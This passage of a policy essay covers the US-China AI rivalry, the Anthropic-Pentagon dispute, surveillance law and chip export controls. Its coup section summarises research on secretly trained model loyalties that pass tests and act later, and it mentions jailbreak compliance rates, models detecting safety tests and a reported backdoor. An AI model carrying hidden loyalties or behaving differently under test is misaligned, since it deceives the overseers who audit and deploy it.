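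Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over the military's lawful use of it.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. But it doesn't justify Hegseth's order to contractors, which on its face would have stopped a company that sews army uniforms from using Claude for its accounting.

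The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limit on surveillance would have barely restricted the military, and the dispute was over who decides. But American law permits a lot that most people would call mass surveillance, so a promise to obey the law rules out less than Parnell's statement suggests.

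### What the law already allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or read private messages. Records that people give to a company get weaker protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court strengthened that protection somewhat by ruling that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company turn over long-term records of a customer's phone location.

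However, the government can buy similar records instead of demanding them. Data brokers collect people's locations from phone apps and advertising networks and sell them. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. The agency's staff needed special permission to search the American part of the data, and had received it five times in two and a half years.

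Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence examined government agencies' purchases of personal data in a 2022 report, released in 2023. They found that the data on sale covered nearly everyone and was the kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. An agency could use it to identify everyone who had attended a protest. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complains that Congress has left Americans "reliant on the whims of private companies".

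AI makes this permission far more powerful because it removes most of the labour of using the data. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to turn a person's movements, purchases and online posts into a useful profile. Profiling the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would keep about a million analysts busy for a year, so no agency would try. If a language model could write each profile for a dollar, the job would cost $260 million, about the price of three fighter jets, without any change in the law.

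Anthropic raised this concern in its negotiations with the Pentagon, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Under an "any lawful use" contract, officials could run purchased data through Claude whenever the government's own lawyers thought it legal. Internal rules restrict how intelligence agencies handle Americans' data, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has profiled the population in this way.

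Amodei called for new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, in a January 2026 essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises the essay's main rule, that democracies may use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. A law would be better than a contract because it would bind every supplier and agency, and would answer the Pentagon's complaint that an unelected company was making the decision.

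### Immigration enforcement

The best-documented US uses of these tools against people inside the country are in immigration enforcement. The Decoder reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software from the data company Palantir to find migrants. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to deport and follow each case. In January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map. Each person's file includes a score for how likely their address is to be correct, and some addresses come from the federal health department.

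Officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares the face of someone in front of them with government photographs. They can't tell who is a citizen by looking, so they inevitably scan citizens too.

The systems ICE uses link records from different agencies and pick out individuals for officers to find, much as the police platform in Xinjiang did. But ICE's stated targets are people the law allows it to deport, while the Xinjiang platform picked out members of an ethnic and religious minority who had often broken no law. People facing deportation can usually take their case to an immigration judge. Those judges work for the Justice Department, but federal courts can review many of their decisions.

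The State Department has come closer to policing opinion. In March 2025 it began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and other groups it lists as terrorist, so that it could cancel the students' visas. The software would work just as well on citizens' accounts. ICE's databases could also be used to find citizens, because a system that can find one group by combining records can find another when somebody changes the search.

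### Seizing power with AI

Surveillance mainly helps people who already govern, but powerful AI might also help a small group take power illegally, even in a long-established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought. Like Anthropic, they worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse a ruler's orders.

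The simplest route to a coup is for a head of government to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its tests, the government and the armed forces would adopt it, and it would act on the loyalty later. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far ahead of everyone else's and use it to plan a takeover, hack into military systems or design weapons. The study recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest AI.

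Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from an assumption made by people who want the US to race, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. If the system could defeat China's armed forces, they argue, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the rest of the United States. Those people might run a company, lead a government project or work in one part of the security services. Courts and Congress could no longer restrain them, and American democracy would survive only if they chose to preserve it. A race makes this more likely because the project must move quickly and in secret, which leaves the public little chance to decide who controls the system.

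The argument works well against people who want the US to race to superintelligence to protect democracy, since they already accept its main assumption, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. It is weaker as a prediction, because Katzke and Futerman don't defend that assumption. Even a decisive advantage would threaten Americans only if a few people could use it without anyone else's consent. Sole control is harder now that three American companies are close together at the frontier, though a company that kept a much stronger model to itself could change that. The government could also require several independent bodies to approve dangerous uses. The danger is therefore much greater from a single, rushed and secret project than from several developers competing in the open.

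Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would address this danger by keeping people involved in decisions to kill. But the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic itself might "poison" a future Claude without the military noticing, which is very close to the secret loyalty that Forethought describes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession helps Anthropic, but it also means that the Pentagon cannot fully check the models it buys from other companies.

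### How strong are the checks?

A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not have fought the government in this way. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so they offer little protection against its security services, though they do sometimes protect privacy against businesses. In 2020 a law professor, Guo Bing, won a case against a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had required visitors to scan their faces. Chinese censors can also remove reports of a dispute, and voters cannot replace the national leadership. Protest sometimes forces the government to retreat, as it did over covid lockdowns, but protesters risk arrest and no court can order the government to back down.

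American courts acted quickly for Anthropic. Lin suspended the president's and defence secretary's orders 17 days after the company sued, and the government obeyed. The lawsuit also made public the Pentagon's memo and its emails with Amodei, so outsiders could see how weak the official reasons were. However, Hegseth had used two laws, and the government needed to win under only one of them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. In November Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on television, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

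Anthropic could also afford the fight. It told the court that the government's measures might cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and it has since gone public at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. A small supplier facing the same threat would probably have signed. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the punishment may have discouraged other companies from objecting even though Lin ruled it illegal.

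Companies' power to refuse is the weakest of these checks. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal the same week showed how quickly the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. A refusal protects the public only if every capable developer refuses. Even a supplier that insists on limits may never learn that a customer has broken them, as Anthropic's arrangement with the military shows. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that an American government might try to compel a company to help, much as Chinese law does, although Anthropic could have challenged such an order in court.

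Ordinary citizens are in a worse position than Anthropic, which knew what the government had done to it because Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media. People under secret surveillance usually don't know, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them or was about to. Secrecy also weakens the press and elections, since journalists can't report what they don't know about and voters can't punish it. Leaks and congressional inquiries sometimes reveal such surveillance, and an American who reports on it has far more legal protection than a Chinese journalist.

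The United States has much stronger checks on government power than China does, but the Pentagon case is better evidence that those checks protect a rich company's right to speak than that they protect the public from surveillance. Nobody asked either court to decide whether the military may use a language model to process purchased data about millions of Americans, and neither court did.

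## Why do some Americans conclude that the US must stay ahead?

People who want the United States to lead in AI argue that its government faces stronger checks than China's. If some government is going to hold enormous power first, they would prefer one that judges and voters can overrule.

Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will shift power between states, so a country that falls far behind will be at the leader's mercy.
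2. The leading country will shape the rules for how everyone else uses AI.
3. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead for repression and military gain.
4. A large lead would give the US time to make AI safe, and bargaining power over China.

If all four premises are true, a narrow lead isn't enough, and the US should widen it, mainly by limiting China's access to chips. The fourth premise matters most for restraint because, if it is true, racing now would allow the US to slow down later.

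### Where the argument came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then to speed up its own development. He argued that a lead of a year or two could then decide a war, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time. With a comfortable lead, he wrote, the US could use some of that time to work on safety and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for not racing.

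In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would deny chips to its adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker essay from January 2026, he treated AI-enabled tyranny as one of AI's main dangers and the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely source of that tyranny.

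Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, gives the most detailed plan for the coalition. Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy and another ten million on weapons. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and defend one another, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met these standards, so China could in principle join, but only if it stopped misusing AI at home. Beijing would probably find that harder to accept than a limit on the size of its models.

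### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper presented the argument as a choice for Washington. The company published it during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, while Congress was debating chip exports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

In the good scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and curbs distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The US can use its lead to press Beijing to cooperate on AI safety.

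In the bad scenario, Washington leaves these channels open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy, army and security services, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems to much of the world. The United States is still slightly ahead, by about as much as it was in late 2026. Anthropic therefore mainly fears that the present gap will continue while AI becomes much more powerful.

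Anthropic estimates that Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of the compute advantage adds a little over three months to the lead provides a rough check. A study that Anthropic cites projects that the US will have about 11 times China's compute if controls tighten. That is about three and a half doublings, or a lead of 11 months if distillation stopped completely. A lead of 24 months would take more than seven doublings, or about a 170-fold advantage. Twelve months therefore looks possible, but 24 would require some other source of advantage.

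Anthropic expects AI that helps to build better AI to give labs with more compute an advantage, since they could run more of it and find better methods sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests this may already be widening the gap between the United States and China.

### Checking the figures

Anthropic wrote that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, gives the same percentages, calculated by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by their performance. McGuire deliberately assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as seemed likely. With the likelier number, Huawei would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

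Epoch AI came to nearly the same result in September 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the most generous estimate. Many of Huawei's chips use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might stay near 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028.

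The Huawei figure is sound, but Chinese labs have more compute than it suggests because they also use chips from other Chinese designers and rent or smuggle American ones. The US advantage in available compute is therefore closer to 16-fold than 25-fold.

The safety figures are more out of date. Anthropic wrote that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek an F. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. The best American labs are clearly ahead on safety, but xAI, which is also American, and France's Mistral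 both got an F, lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

Anthropic's third figure was that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The numbers come from CAISI and apply only when the tester uses a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 94% figure covers only one DeepSeek model, R1-0528, which was a year old when Anthropic cited it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported mixed results for newer models, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro still weak and some Qwen and Kimi models holding up better. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models, though by August its risk measures had risen severalfold.

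The DeepSeek figure was accurate, but it is a poor summary of Chinese models in late 2026. It is also weak evidence about the Communist Party's intentions, because a model that helps criminals is as dangerous to Chinese cities as to American ones.

### What officials say

The Trump administration also wants to keep the lead, but its leading officials talk more about winning than about repression. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for slower development, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said he wanted the US to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he said Beijing had been "very fair with us" in recent years and described a "great relationship" with Xi Jinping. Those comments are hard to reconcile with the third premise. House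 Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to the usual security argument. He wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent states the first premise most starkly. If China pulled away in AI, he said on September 8, "then nothing else would matter", and even America's large defence budget would not protect it. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* described the comments as partly aimed at Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. A warning about China is useful in that dispute whether or not China is close to pulling away.

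The companies and the administration draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Amodei wants the government to require outside testing of the strongest models and to be able to block dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that a lead makes such rules easier to adopt, while Trump treats rules as a threat to the lead.

They also disagree about selling chips to China. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of weaker AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire calculates has more than six times the processing power of the best chip China could previously buy. Someone who expects Beijing to build a tyranny with AI would find these sales very hard to justify, but someone who mainly wants American companies to win could see them as a success.

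### Does the leader write the rules?

The second premise has support outside the AI companies. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* compares AI to the internet, whose basic design reflected an American preference for openness and free speech. The comparison also counts against the premise. China adopted the same internet protocols and built the Great Firewall on top of them, so American leadership did not determine how Beijing used the technology.

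Influence also depends on which models people use, and the best model isn't always the most popular. Anthropic warns that cheap Chinese models could win customers worldwide even if they are slightly worse. It is less clear that these models would spread Chinese values. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Foreign users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove the censorship. But CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American ones, and few users will retrain a model to fix that.

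The second premise supports the case for staying ahead only if Washington uses its position to set standards. Trump has so far been reluctant to do that.

### Would a lead protect people in China?

The longer lead in Anthropic's good scenario would only delay the Chinese police's access to better models. They would get models as good as the American ones of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Until then, they could use models as good as the American ones of 2026 or 2027.

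Chip limits also would not stop the state from screening everyone's messages. If a billion people each sent 100 messages a day, at 50 tokens per message (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), they would produce five trillion tokens a day. If one chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second, about 6,000 chips could screen every message. Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year.

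Close investigation takes far more computing. An AI agent building a case against someone might read thousands of documents and reason at length about each, so a shortage of chips would limit how many people the state could investigate this way. Chip controls therefore offer some protection to dissidents the police would otherwise have investigated, but very little to the general public.

Advocates of a US lead can point to researchers at the surveillance company Geedge, who complained in 2024 that they lacked chips. The advocates' stronger argument is that a lead would mainly protect people outside China, by keeping Beijing from coercing its neighbours or equipping other autocrats. But the case for a lead then depends mostly on what China would do abroad.

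### From repression at home to conduct abroad

Many advocates of a US lead treat the Party's record at home as evidence of how it would behave towards other countries. The political scientists Caprioli and Trumbore found some support for this in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes* (2006). States that abused their own citizens were more likely to use force first in a dispute with another state. One explanation is that rulers who use violence to settle disputes at home get used to it and do the same abroad.

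Dictatorships also differ in how often they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared regimes by whether officials could punish the leader and whether the leader came from the military. Personal dictators and military rulers started more conflicts than democracies did. Civilian regimes whose officials could remove the leader were about as peaceful as democracies, although many of these regimes were very repressive.

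China's leaders seemed to depend more on other officials before Xi Jinping concentrated power and, in 2018, abolished the presidential term limit. By Weeks' reasoning, China has become more dangerous since then, even if its citizens were no freer before. AI could add to the danger if it made Xi less dependent on officials who might object to a war.

China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, though its repression at home since then has included the 1989 massacre in Beijing and the mass detentions in Xinjiang. It has used force on a smaller scale, including a deadly border fight with Indian soldiers in 2020 and repeated clashes with Philippine ships. The United States treats its citizens far better but has fought many more wars over the same period. Americans who judged only by how each country treats its own people would have expected China to fight more wars than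 the United States.

Whether repressive states cheat on agreements is a separate question, and the Soviet record is mixed. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty with the US, while American inspectors watched. At the same time it ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. The same government kept one agreement and broke the other, so its character can't explain the difference, but the chance of getting caught probably explains much of it.

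Beijing's best-known disputed promise is its 1984 treaty commitment to Britain to preserve Hong Kong's freedoms for 50 years after 1997. In 2020 it imposed a sweeping national security law on the city. Britain has since declared China in breach of the treaty, which Beijing denies. This is good evidence that Beijing won't keep a promise that threatens its political control. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would break a limit on the size of AI models, because such a limit wouldn't stop the Party from policing its citizens. An agreement to ban AI surveillance would be much more like the Hong Kong treaty, and Beijing probably wouldn't keep it.

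Advocates have two good replies. A state that behaves well while it is weak may stop once it is strong, so China's record may be a poor guide to what it would do with superintelligence. Repression also makes cheating harder to detect. An American engineer who learns of a secret training run can go to a journalist or to Congress, but a Chinese engineer who did so would risk prison. So the Party's treatment of its citizens is a better reason to insist on inspections than to assume it intends to cheat.

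### Can a lead produce an agreement?

Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US has a large lead. Bessent made the same claim on the day Anthropic's paper came out. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because the US was ahead, and would not be having them if China were equally far ahead.

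The case for staying ahead has some logic. A government that is behind has reason to talk, since an agreement might slow the leader down. A country with a long lead also has time to stop and test a dangerous model, while one that is only weeks ahead may lose its lead if it pauses at all.

But the leader has to want a deal too, and the further ahead it is, the less it gains from one. The follower may also refuse terms that would keep it behind for good. In 1946, when only the US had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. These two cases aren't conclusive, since much else had changed by 1972, but they don't suggest that the best time for an agreement is when one side is far ahead.

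The 2026 talks are weak evidence for Bessent's view. They began when the US was some seven or eight months ahead, so China did not have to be 12 to 24 months behind before it would negotiate. They have also produced little restraint. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

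The way the US pursues a lead can also make talks harder. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, export controls and the blacklisting of companies are now the chief Chinese grievance. Several people at the conference also argued that the shortage of compute leaves Chinese labs with less of it for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and labs with plenty of compute might well use it to build stronger models instead.

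Advocates can reply that Washington could trade a lead away later, for example by easing chip controls in return for inspections. That would be a good use of a lead, but the US would have to decide in advance roughly how large a lead is enough, and the people Zilan Qian interviewed in Washington could not give a figure.

A lead over China gives American labs time for safety work only if they use it for that, and each lab also has American rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Even if China were two years behind, Anthropic would still have to worry about OpenAI, so the lead would do little for safety unless the government or an agreement among the companies restrained them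 all.

### Export controls and the companies that profit

The case for export controls is that compute is the one important area in which the US is far ahead, and selling China the chips would give away that advantage. McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. With those chips, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could each build a data centre larger than any that existed in late 2025.

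Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own industry and that the US would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The market has moved as they predicted. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese designers will make nearly 90% of the AI chips sold in China in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. Beijing caused part of this shift by telling companies to buy Chinese chips. But chips are scarce in China, so even a large share of the market doesn't amount to much computing power, as Huawei's 4% shows. The controls have probably helped Chinese chip companies but hurt Chinese AI labs.

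Nvidia has lost the most. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024 and expected 8% in 2026, and in May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was zero. Morgan Stanley estimates that the market could be worth $67 billion a year by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). A company with that much at stake will naturally take a favorable view of selling to China. The US government also gained a financial interest in these sales when it took 15% of the revenue from them. Bessent said the money would help pay down the national debt and that the arrangement could be a model for other industries, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025).

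American AI labs gain from the controls. Chinese models compete with theirs at a fraction of the price, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers, who want more than it can make. Anthropic also asks Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal and the administration to promote American AI abroad, and both would help its business. Amodei says Anthropic has given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so money can't be its only motive.

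These interests are a good reason to check each side's figures. Anthropic's main figure on chips has independent support, since McGuire and Epoch AI, who don't sell AI models, found much the same. The claim that a large lead would bring Beijing to an agreement has no independent support, and Anthropic would profit from the policies based on it even if no agreement came.

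## What does Beijing suspect Washington of?

Chinese officials and scholars suspect that American talk about security hides an effort to keep China weak. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes one of the milder versions in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Many in China, Xiao writes, see American-led AI rules as an exclusive system, with "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind the language of security. The suspicion covers chips, safety proposals, hacking, international rules and the survival of the Communist Party, and the evidence for it is much better in some of these areas than in others.

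### Chips and containment

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to receive advanced chips, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on to China. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies got 90 days to obtain licences (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused the US of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese technology (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). On December 4 he warned of a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News, *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

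Chinese observers see the rule as continuing a policy that three American administrations have shared. Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces that policy in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Trump's first administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden's restricted whole technologies that China needs to build frontier AI, including chipmaking machines and, from 2024, high-bandwidth memory. Biden's officials called this a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai says the controls kept expanding to cover more of them. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

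American officials have long answered that the controls protect national security without restricting ordinary trade. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that the US did not intend them to stifle China's modernisation. But in September 2022, three weeks before the first sweeping chip controls, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

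On frontier AI, the Chinese suspicion is mostly right, and Anthropic's *2028* paper openly asks for a US lead. There is less support for the broader charge that Washington wants to stop China from developing at all. A government with that aim would be unlikely to have agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Even Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar whom the Global Times quoted criticizing the November rule, thought Washington had issued it hastily because of political pressure and power struggles between departments, which sounds more like improvisation than a long-term plan.

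Chinese commentators often claim that American pressure only makes China stronger. Cai is more cautious, arguing that restrictions first raise costs, then encourage Chinese substitutes, and might produce a leap in ability only after a long time. If companies merely duplicate one another's work or build poor substitutes, the gap could become harder to close. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Gulf News.

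Washington also accuses Chinese developers of theft through distillation. When American security agencies made the accusation in September, China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, soon after imposing sanctions on Chinese companies over stolen trade secrets. The ministry replied that Chinese AI had advanced through basic research and sustained investment (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

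The ministry is right that distillation is common. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that copies it has to get around Anthropic's restrictions. Distillation also can't explain everything Chinese labs have achieved, and Americans who attribute all of it to theft give Chinese researchers good reason to feel that none of their successes will be recognized.

### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

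Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals would make the United States' lead in AI permanent, since it would stay ahead if both countries stopped where they are. Amodei's September 2026 essay added to this suspicion by calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chips for China. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily likened the American companies behind the idea to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

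Beijing has objected to a freeze before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. China, which had no bomb yet, denounced the treaty as a trick to preserve their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the following year. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, after building its own arsenal and just after finishing a last series of tests. Beijing may therefore accept limits on AI once it no longer expects them to keep China behind.

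Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has asked, if the US wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's plan does not adequately address this problem for Chinese labs, which would have to accept both a slower pace and fewer chips.

The Trump administration can reply that it never offered a freeze, since the president and the Speaker of the House both oppose slowing down. But according to Qi (2026), in the Global Times report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts think the American camps for and against a slowdown both want to contain China and differ only about how. They have a point, because many people in both camps support chip controls. Still, if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American position on the pace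 of AI could be evidence against the theory.

### Hacking and war

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, described six risks from AI in an official magazine. On hacking, he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find software flaws in bulk and exploit them automatically. He saw this as a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure, in a passage that the finance site 金融界 reproduces in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

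The way Anthropic released Mythos made this worse. The company judged the model too easy to misuse and gave it only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) calls this an "exclusive AI club". Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to Chen's ministry. Members can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and an American agency could use it to find flaws in Chinese ones, but Chinese defenders can't use it.

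In June Washington went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic thought the problem too narrow to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. A newer Fable model was on sale by September, but the order had shown foreign customers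 that Washington could cut off their access to an American model without warning.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote in an August editorial that Chinese cybersecurity authorities believe the US is already building frontier models into attacks on Chinese infrastructure. The editorial cites no specific attack, but Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American intelligence had broken into Huawei's servers years ago. Washington says that it restricts these models to keep them away from attackers, and that China is the aggressor. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside US power, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis.

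Chinese suspicion now extends to American AI models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Americans have similar worries about Chinese models.

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on enough of them surviving an attack to strike back. In the CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Qi Haotian explains that AI could undermine this deterrent by improving reconnaissance, which might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's missiles first. The weaker side might then fire its missiles in a crisis for fear of losing them. This risk exists even if neither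 country has built such a system, because the weaker side only has to doubt that its missiles are safe.

### Who writes the rules?

Xiao complains that some countries are hurrying to settle AI rules among allies and leaving China out. American policy gives grounds for this complaint. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan aims to sell allies a complete American package of chips, models, software and standards, and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Washington has also formed Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that cooperate on the supply chain for chips and AI.

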